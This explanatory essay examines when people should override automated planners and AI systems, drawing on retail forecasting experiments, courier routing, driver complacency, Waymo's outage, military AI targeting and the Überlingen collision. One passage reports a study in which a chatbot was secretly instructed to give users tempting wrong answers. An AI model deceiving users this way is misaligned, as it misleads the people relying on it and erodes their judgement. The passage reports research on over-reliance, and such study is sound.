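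*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares it with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The framework separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss) from what they lose by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

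Suppose that two dispatchers each disagree with the planner 100 times, that the planner is wrong in 10 of those cases, and that the available information is enough to identify them. Each dispatcher overrides 10 plans. The first overrides the 10 wrong ones and saves 200 minutes. The second chooses at random, so on average she overrides one wrong plan and nine right ones, for a net loss of 16 minutes. Because they override equally often, the whole difference of 216 minutes is discrimination loss. Telling the second dispatcher to trust the planner more, or less, would not teach her which plans to reject.

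Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their opinions. Overriding the AI has almost no value in such a task, however carefully people do it.

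*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to test whether operators have useful private information. The test compares the best result achievable from the AI's predictions alone with the best result achievable from those predictions and the human decisions together. If the second result is no better, the human decisions add no useful information to the AI's predictions. The comparison is harder for ambulance routing than for tasks with known correct answers. A dispatch log records how long the ambulance took on the ring road, but someone has to estimate how long it would have taken through the centre.

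## What happened when people overruled planning software?

A retail chain can measure the effect of overrides more directly than an ambulance service can. It stocks thousands of products in hundreds of stores, so it can follow its employees' overrides in some cases, ignore them in others, and compare the profits. Researchers ran two such experiments with car parts. Overrides cut profitability by 5.77% in the first and raised it by 4.92% in the second.

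### Two experiments with car parts

For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with an American car-parts retailer whose buyers, known as merchants, choose what its stores carry. This is hard to do by intuition. A car has about 30,000 parts, stock turns over only about once a year, and a customer whose car has broken down will not wait for a back order, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The retailer's tool used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to forecast demand for each part in each store, and flagged poor sellers for removal. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts on the shelves.

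The retailer wanted to know whether its merchants were overriding the tool out of pride or because they had knowledge the tool lacked. For 12 months it followed the merchants' decisions in most stores, but for each part it followed the tool in about 15% of stores, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, the merchants' overrides are the most likely cause of any difference in profit between the two groups.

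The 5.77% loss is an average over very different products. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts in the growth stage, which are new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority.

Interviews suggested that the merchants' advantage came from their frequent conversations with the manufacturers that supply them, which the tool had no access to. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows how a new part is selling long before an independent retailer has any sales history for it. For a ten-year-old part, the same merchant probably has little to add to the sales data.

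In the second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then determined the stocking. Letting them change it was 4.92% more profitable on average than leaving the forecasts alone.

According to a web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, by 13% to 17% on average.

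Most of those changes made little difference to profit. When the researchers ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin, changes to the top tenth produced 66% of the net gain, and changes to the top fifth produced 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the changes reduced profit, although the evidence for one is weak. On these estimates, letting merchants adjust only the top 30% of products would have gained about 7% more than letting them adjust everything. The ambulance service in the earlier example faced the same choice about which calls to review.

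The merchants' changes again helped most with new products. They reduced the average squared forecast error by about 60% for products in the growth stage, though these were only 3% of the products. For established products as a whole, accuracy hardly changed.

Merchants' changes added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but did not measurably improve forecast accuracy for either group. This may be because a forecast error of ten units costs far more on an expensive part than on a cheap one. A company that judges overrides only by forecast accuracy could therefore misjudge their value.

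The appendix also explains how a merchant with real information can still make forecasts worse. Call the algorithm's error ε and the merchant's change η. The variance of the error measures how widely the forecasts scatter around true demand. After the merchant's change, it is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The second term always adds scatter, because merchants also change forecasts that were fine. The third is negative if they tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. The scatter falls only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η), so a merchant's information has to be good enough for the third term to remove more scatter than the second adds.

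In the experiment, the changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. By the same formula, making every change an eighth smaller would have been best, but would have increased the reduction only to about 1,810. On average, these merchants were moving the forecasts by nearly the right amount.

### Should people correct the forecast or the decision?

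The two results seem to suggest that people should be allowed to change a planner's inputs but not its output. One good reason is that a merchant who hears from a supplier that a part is selling fast has learned something about demand, but not much about which of several hundred stores should carry it. If she raises the forecast, the algorithm can use her information and still choose the stores. If she instead keeps the part in every store, she also discards whatever the algorithm had right about individual stores.

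The experiments don't establish the rule, however, because they covered different products. In the first, merchants made decisions only about parts that the tool had flagged as poor sellers. In the second, nearly all the gain came from the products that earned the most, and changes to some of the weaker ones lost money. If the second experiment had covered only weak sellers, overrides might have done harm there too.

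Product age explains less of the contrast. Growth products were a small part of both samples, and in the second experiment merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins. The merchants may have improved. George Mason University reported after the first experiment that Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning more experiments with the same retailer, so the merchants in the second experiment may have known how badly the earlier overrides had turned out.

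A direct test would let merchants change the forecast for some products and the final decision for other, similar ones. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* comes closer to this with a laboratory experiment and a field study. They compare several ways of using human judgement with an algorithm, including adjusting the algorithm's output, feeding the person's judgement into the model as an input, and combining the two forecasts. A new method, Human-Guided Learning, was more accurate than any of these. It trains the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights on the human judgement and the model's own predictions. This suggests that giving a person's opinion the right weight may matter more than the point at which it enters the calculation. However, the comparison is based on accuracy, which was a poor predictor of profit in the car-parts experiment.

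Correcting the inputs also works only when an input is wrong. If the stock manager knows that Thursday's delivery has been cancelled, he can correct the delivery record, rerun the planner, and get a sensible order. But if the planner puts too small a penalty on leaving hospitals without fluid, the order may be wrong even when every record is accurate. He could then fix it through the inputs only by entering a demand forecast he knows is false, which would mislead colleagues who use the same forecast to plan lorries and staff. It would be better to change the order openly and report the faulty penalty.

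### How well do people choose what to override?

In another study of a car-parts retailer, summarised in FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, four accounting researchers looked at individual decisions. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations. The researchers estimate that 38% of all decisions were overrides the managers probably should not have made, and another 10% were recommendations they accepted but might have improved. Overall, the managers were right 53% of the time. The other two figures in this table come from subtraction, and the total is slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

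| Share of all decisions | Recommendation needed changing | Recommendation was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode it | 10% | 38% |
| Manager accepted it | 10% | 43% |

In this category, the managers overrode half of the recommendations that needed changing and 47% of those that didn't, so they identified the bad recommendations about as well as chance would have. Their overrides could still have produced a net benefit, but only if a good override gained nearly four times as much as a mistaken one lost.

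The managers' judgement added value for new products, which have little sales history, and for products with volatile demand. They were also slightly more likely to override the software in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6% higher for a part with volatile demand than for a stable one. These differences were hardly enough to make up for all the sound recommendations the managers rejected.

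Some of the mistakes came from pressure rather than poor judgement. The retailer supplied its own stores and also independent ones, whose owners were careful with cash and regarded the software as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the software equally often for both kinds of store, but their overrides reduced the stock 37% of the time for independent stores and only 7% of the time for company stores. The researchers judge that this led to worse decisions, because managers often turned down parts that would probably have sold. An owner short of money may disagree, since even a part that eventually sells ties up cash until then.

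Grocery planners in a much larger data set intervened far less often. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports that researchers at the German logistics university analysed 30 million AI forecasts for a European grocery retailer. Planners adjusted about 5% of the forecasts, and no more than half of the adjustments improved the result. Some planners corrected for weather or a discount that the forecasts already included.

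It is less clear whether people should step in more when demand is hard to predict. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold to a large online retailer in China. They compared full automation with forecasting in which people intervened either only at the main steps or at every step. Human intervention helped most in long-range forecasts with low uncertainty and was least likely to help in short-range forecasts with high uncertainty.

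That appears to contradict the finding that managers did well with volatile car parts. Both findings could hold if demand was uncertain for different reasons. If a part is new, a supplier may have information that the software lacks. If sales vary at random, nobody can predict next week's figure, and a person who reacts to each change adds noise. The studies also used different products and measures. Revilla and colleagues estimated the effects by matching products on price, turnover and category, so unmeasured differences may have influenced their result.

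Companies may be able to identify some bad overrides before they take effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at a firm where managers could override prices set by an algorithm. The overrides varied widely in quality and could reduce profit, especially those the researchers had predicted would do badly. A firm with such predictions could ask for a second opinion on the doubtful overrides and let the others through. It would need to be careful with new products, because predictions based on past overrides may not account for what a manager has just heard from a supplier.

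### Couriers who choose their own route

Delivery drivers often ignore the planned order of their stops. Li and Phillips (2018) found that 75% of deliveries did not follow it. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, cite that figure and try to measure what couriers do instead and how much time they lose by doing so.

The data come from Cainiao, a large Chinese logistics company, and cover about 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai over six months. The researchers did not know what navigation software the couriers had, so they calculated the best routes themselves. They trained a model to predict the time between any two addresses, including the time to hand over the parcel, and solved the travelling salesman problem for 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops. After each delivery they recalculated the best remaining route, so that one early detour would not make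 every later choice look wrong. The study therefore compares couriers' choices with a theoretical optimum, and some couriers may never have been shown a recommended route.

The couriers went to the calculated next stop 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time with two parcels left, but less than 30% of the time with 14 or more. Being next on the best route made a stop 1.65 times as likely to be chosen, other things being equal, but distance mattered more. If the calculated stop was over 37% further away than another, in both distance and time, the couriers were more likely to choose the closer one. They also preferred stops on the outer edge of the remaining area, which shrinks the territory left to cover. Like the UPS drivers who hated driving past a parcel, they seem to have favoured quick progress over a shorter day.

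By the model's estimates, the median route that a courier chose would take 54% longer than the best one, and only about 6% of couriers' routes would be at least as fast.

Those figures probably overstate the loss. The same model picked the fastest route and estimated the time for the courier's route, so the courier's route could hardly come out faster. Similarly, UPS managers could hardly beat ORION in a game scored with its own map and costs. The model's predictions also contained errors, and a search for the fastest route tends to pick roads whose times the model has underestimated. Even on the routes that couriers drove, the typical journey took 51% longer than predicted. Nobody drove the calculated routes to check whether they would also have taken longer than predicted.

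The couriers may also have known things that the data left out. A courier might visit an office before it closes or wait until a customer is at home, but the data had no information about customers or parcels. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul tested one such explanation, that couriers left the best route to avoid traffic. If so, those who strayed furthest should have finished sooner than the model predicted for the roads they took. The researchers found no such relationship, so traffic is an unlikely explanation, but their test does not rule out reasons such as closing times.

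Experience made little difference on the typical route, where new and experienced couriers both chose an order about 55% slower than the best one. The study counts a courier as experienced after just 11 days in the company. But new couriers had more of the very bad routes, which raised their average to 125% slower, against 83% for experienced couriers. An organisation that wanted to prevent the worst delays could concentrate on those few routes and leave most couriers' choices alone.

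The researchers suggest showing couriers only two or three good options for the next stop and hiding the remaining addresses, but they have not tested this. It might stop a courier from making a very poor choice, but it would also hide the information she needs to notice when all the options are bad.

### Why people accept or reject a plan

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (2026), by McKinley, Brau and colleagues, describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made larger corrections after poor forecasts from a system labelled AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. The researchers attribute this to disappointment, because people expect more of AI. People still lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were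 too low, and intervened less as the system improved.

Algorithm aversion can therefore fade if users see the system perform well. Giving them some control may also help. In their review of earlier research, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who demonstrated algorithm aversion in experiments in 2015 and reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

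Greater acceptance is useful only if the plans are better than what people would have done without them. In a field experiment, Kawaguchi (2021) studied workers who choose the products for vending machines. They often ignored an algorithm's advice and did no worse for it. They followed the algorithm more often when it took their own beliefs into account. Letting people make small adjustments to win them over can also backfire. For example, a merchant may accept a tool because she can alter its forecasts, then make them worse by altering the wrong ones.

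Planning software can also give advice on how to do a task instead of a finished decision. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) found that people performed better when given tips derived from machine learning. People need time to work out how a tip applies to their case, so tips suit a stock manager who has hours to decide better than a dispatcher who has seconds.

Sometimes people reject a plan because they can't carry it out. Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers who received box-size recommendations from an algorithm. Some were impossible to follow because the algorithm lacked information that the workers had. Others would have worked but took more effort, so the workers chose a different box. The two problems look the same in a record that shows only how often workers change boxes. The first calls for better data about the goods. For the second, the warehouse has to decide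 whether the saving in cardboard is worth the extra work, and whether the time it allows for packing an order includes that work.

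## Can people notice a bad plan in time to stop it?

The dispatcher has ten seconds to notice and stop a bad plan, and the drone supervisor has a few minutes, while a merchant who doubts a sales forecast can come back to it tomorrow. The earlier ambulance example assumed that dispatchers catch 60% of wrong plans. Real operators may do better or worse, depending on how attentive they can stay, how much time they have, how many plans arrive at once, and whether they hear about problems others have already found.

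### Looking straight at the problem

Drivers supervising an automated car face a simple version of this task. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of very reliable automated driving, the vehicle in front left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the driver had to avoid. Of the 76 drivers who were supposed to supervise the automation, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

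Neither reminders to supervise nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, and the paper concludes that they saw the object without understanding that they needed to act. An employer who used a camera to check that a drone supervisor was watching her screen would miss this kind of failure. The 28% may not apply to real roads, since people on a test track might assume that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous.

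This kind of trust is often reasonable. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. Suppose a planner is wrong once in 1,000 routes and a dispatcher sees 50 routes per shift. On average she sees one bad route every 20 shifts, and checking the other 999 finds nothing. She can get into the habit of not checking carefully, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

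In 2016 GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, announced that participants in an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues had followed a robot away from the exit during a simulated fire. Robinette told Computerworld (2016) that people generally trust their GPS, "maybe a little bit too much", and that he was a bit surprised to see the same with robots. In other experiments without a simulated emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The urgency may have made people more willing to follow the robot, although the experiments may have differed in other ways.

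The more recent *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) looks at chatbots, and uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In its first experiment, 359 people answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

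That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. A faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged across all questions, including the many on which people never consulted it.

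Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not measurably less confident. The tasks were puzzles, and a dispatcher who knows the local roads may be better at spotting a bad route. Still, an operator usually checks a plan because she has some doubt, so anything that raises her confidence without improving her judgement makes a check less likely.

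### How long does a check take?

In a second experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. When participants answered without the chatbot, they got 32.6% of questions right under the time limit and 46.9% with no limit. Some of that difference comes from people who ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. The time limit did not measurably change how well they told good advice from bad. People in a hurry therefore gained a lot from a correct chatbot but rarely recovered from a wrong one. An ambulance service with an accurate planner might reasonably want its dispatchers to follow the planner when time is short, but it should expect them to miss most of the planner's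 errors.

Handing over a task also slows people's reactions. The driving simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers responded to hazards significantly later when automation was steering than when they drove themselves, which left them less time before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. A supervisor has to work out what to do next, while someone who is steering already has a rough idea.

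The dispatcher's ten seconds must cover the crew's reaction as well as her own. She might take three seconds to notice the ring-road route, four to connect it with the radio report about the lorry, and two to select the central route. The crew might then need three more to hear the change and act on it. That makes 12 seconds, so the ambulance would already have passed the junction, even though nobody was slow. Even a window as long as the average response would be too short about half the time.

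### When every car asks at once

A check that normally takes seconds can take much longer when many machines need one at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a surge of requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed some answers, so waiting cars added to the congestion.

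According to Waymo figures cited in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 of the company's cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. Some of the stops may have had nothing to do with the backlog, since traffic was gridlocked anyway.

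At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 had been on duty, there would have been about 12 cars per assistant. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority noted that Waymo declined to give the actual ratio of remote operators to cars.

Such a system can fail suddenly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose a hypothetical company's assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 80, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. Years of good performance at 60 requests a minute would not have shown the company what happens at 80. Waymo, for example, had found its confirmation procedure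 effective during smaller outages.

The calculation of when review is worthwhile used a fixed delay for each check, but here the delay depends on how many other checks are waiting. Staffing for the average day does not help much, because a power cut can prompt every car to request a check at once.

The people the cars blocked also had trouble reaching Waymo. The SFMTA filing records 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to the company's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. At 5:14 p.m. the city sent an ambulance, which came upon a disabled Waymo car. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The dispatchers knew what was wrong and which car had to move but could not move it, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

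According to the filing, the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage, and most emergency calls had nothing to do with the cars. But the hotline's weakness was known before the outage. The filing describes five hotline calls on a single day in June 2025, lasting 38 minutes in total, that got no effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

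Waymo has since changed its software so that the company can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars that reach dark traffic signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This prevents the backlog by removing the human check. Its safety depends on how often the assistants had been stopping cars from making a bad choice. If they nearly always agreed with the car, their answers mostly added delay.

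### Approving targets at high tempo

Waymo's cars waited for an answer, which at least made the shortage of reviewers visible. Reviewers under pressure to keep up may instead approve each plan after a glance, which hides the shortage because the records will still show a human decision for every plan.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief raises this worry about Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The system does not fire weapons; people validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. But the article asks when tired analysts begin to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer assess.

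The number of targets alone is not enough for an outsider to judge whether the review is real. They would also need to know how many analysts there are and how many targets they reject. Checking 12,000 targets for five minutes each takes 1,000 hours, which is a normal week's work for 25 people. Five people doing the same job in a week would have one minute per target.

A glance would not be enough if the software makes many mistakes. In Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from a 2024 report, so the current system may do better. Ukrainian drone makers also told the paper that they doubted automatic targeting, partly because their targets are camouflaged.

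Ukraine no longer requires human approval for some tasks. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules that people set beforehand. This is the "boxed autonomy" described in the first section. The argument is strongest when the object is plainly an attacking drone and a delay of seconds would let it through. It is much weaker when the target is a building, because a building won't move while someone reviews the decision.

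The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Gaza. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often approved, with little scrutiny, targets chosen by a system called Lavender, despite evidence that as many as 10% were wrong.

### The school in Minab

Sometimes a person notices the error, but the people who could act on it never find out. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Reports of the number of dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200, most of them children. Officials cited by the New York Times said an American investigation had found the United States responsible.

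The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what went wrong. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. It remains unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

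Three sources later told CNN (2026) that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and had then approved strikes, including the one on the school. This complicates the earlier account, but both can be true. Commanders might have seen a warning that an entry was old without learning that one analyst had already found out what had changed. If so, better links between databases would have solved only part of the problem, because the commanders had a reason to check and went ahead anyway.

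The military's use of AI in the campaign is well established, but the role AI played is less certain than some headlines suggest. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the military relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported that the command in charge used Anthropic's Claude model for tasks including intelligence assessments and target identification. The Decoder adds that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

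None of this shows that either system selected the school or moved it up the list. Keating describes Maven's part in the strike as an open question and outdated data as the likely cause. People working through the same database by hand could have made the same mistake. AI may still have contributed by producing targets faster than staff could check them, but showing that would require evidence of how long anyone spent checking this one. Keating also cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir, which makes Maven, has since upgraded the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it makes recommendations. This might catch an old entry if the software can find the newer information.

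### A false report that someone caught

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The story rests on four anonymous sources, and according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, neither the Pentagon nor the command involved had issued a statement.

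According to these sources, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined secret and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and halted the operation.

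The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A rough chatbot answer might have prompted a colleague to ask for the source, but this report was formatted like any other. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad officers have always failed to question their data, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. The United States was also at war over Iran's nuclear ambitions, so a report of a shipment of nuclear components may not have surprised anyone enough to make them check it.

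Accounts of the incident do not explain what prompted the closer look, so it is hard to know whether the military has a reliable safeguard or was lucky. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. There was time for a closer look because organising a boarding takes hours and a ship cannot go far in the meantime.

### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues treat human oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk, and they propose four conditions for it to be effective. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation.

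The first is causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor with a broken stop button has only a "pseudo-option", and so does one whose objections the organisation routinely ignores. A working control can also be useless if there is too little time to use it. The San Francisco dispatchers lacked causal power while they were on hold.

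Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it. The knowledge need not be perfect. The Volvo drivers who crashed had working brakes and could see the object, but did not realise that they would have to avoid it themselves.

Under the third condition, self-control, the person must be able to choose a course of action and carry it out. This includes being able to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Very fast decisions can still meet the condition, since they count a reflexive grab for the stop button as self-controlled.

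Finally, the person needs fitting intentions: wanting to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Organisations can weaken these intentions by accident. If operators must write a report for each override, some will let a doubtful plan through to avoid the paperwork. Others may override good plans to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can encourage fitting intentions by making the work motivating, although they may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest.

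The first three conditions are also the ones Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. A supervisor without real options may therefore feel detached from the outcome as well as powerless to change it.

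These conditions come from philosophical, legal and psychological analysis rather than from a test of which supervisors succeed. They are also little help in estimating how many good plans a supervisor will reject. A dispatcher could meet all four and still lose more time through mistaken overrides and slow checks than she saves.

Large organisations often split the knowledge needed to notice a bad plan and the power to stop it between different people. In Minab, the analyst had the knowledge and the commanders had the power. Either the analyst's note had to reach a commander who would act on it, or the analyst needed a way to put the target on hold until somebody had looked at the building again.

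## When must operators follow the machine against their own judgement?

Operators sometimes have no time to put a plan on hold. Two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute left, so aviation now requires pilots to follow the on-board collision warning even if they think it is wrong. Air forces and air-defence units have faced similar questions. These systems are older automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, rather than AI that learns from data. The lessons therefore don't transfer directly to a modern route planner, but they draw on decades of use and on accidents that investigators have reconstructed second by second.

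### How two aircraft avoid each other

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, explains how it works.

1. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates the distance from the time a reply takes, and finds the direction with a special antenna.
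2. Every second, it recalculates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest. Above 20,000 feet, if they are due to pass too close in less than 48 seconds, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
3. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", which is an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The logic avoids crossing the flight paths, so the higher aircraft normally climbs.
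4. The pilot switches off the autopilot and begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, aiming for 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS instructs the crew to climb or descend at 2,500.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and each can climb or descend 600 feet before their paths cross. If both crews follow their instructions, the aircraft pass 1,200 feet apart. If one crew complies and the other stays level, they pass 600 feet apart. But if one crew complies and the other does the opposite of its instruction, both aircraft move 600 feet in the same direction and remain at the same height. Going the wrong way is therefore worse than staying level, because it cancels the separation the other crew created by complying.

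### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller working alone in Zurich was handling both planes and, at a second workstation, a late arrival on a different frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the planes collided and tried eleven times to phone him, but maintenance work had disconnected the direct lines.

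| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts to order the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
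| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The copilot mentioned the instruction again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody responded. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

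The controller gave his order too late to keep the aircraft at the required distance, but BFU found that the order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations showed that the first TCAS instructions would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

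TCAS could reverse its instructions, but only if the aircraft had already swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 feet apart in altitude. The designers had set such limits because frequent reversals would undermine pilots' trust. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, so the gap stayed below 100 feet and TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have triggered a reversal. In a simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the modification produced enough separation, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the new instruction.

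The Tupolev's commander may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite instruction. His manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, but also listed the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The BFU called the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and concluded that a crew must follow a resolution advisory without delay because the pilot has no better basis for a decision.

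### The rule today, and how well pilots follow it

The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) requires pilots to obey the collision avoidance system's instructions immediately, even when they contradict air traffic control.

Under American guidance from 2001, a crew could disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the flight, or if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it. The second exception is easy to misuse. The Tupolev's commander had seen the Boeing, but it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots, too fast for either crew to avoid the other by eye. The controller then told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was on their right, when it was on their left.

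German guidance added that a pilot who decided not to follow an advisory should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This rule limits the harm from a mistaken override. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet below it.

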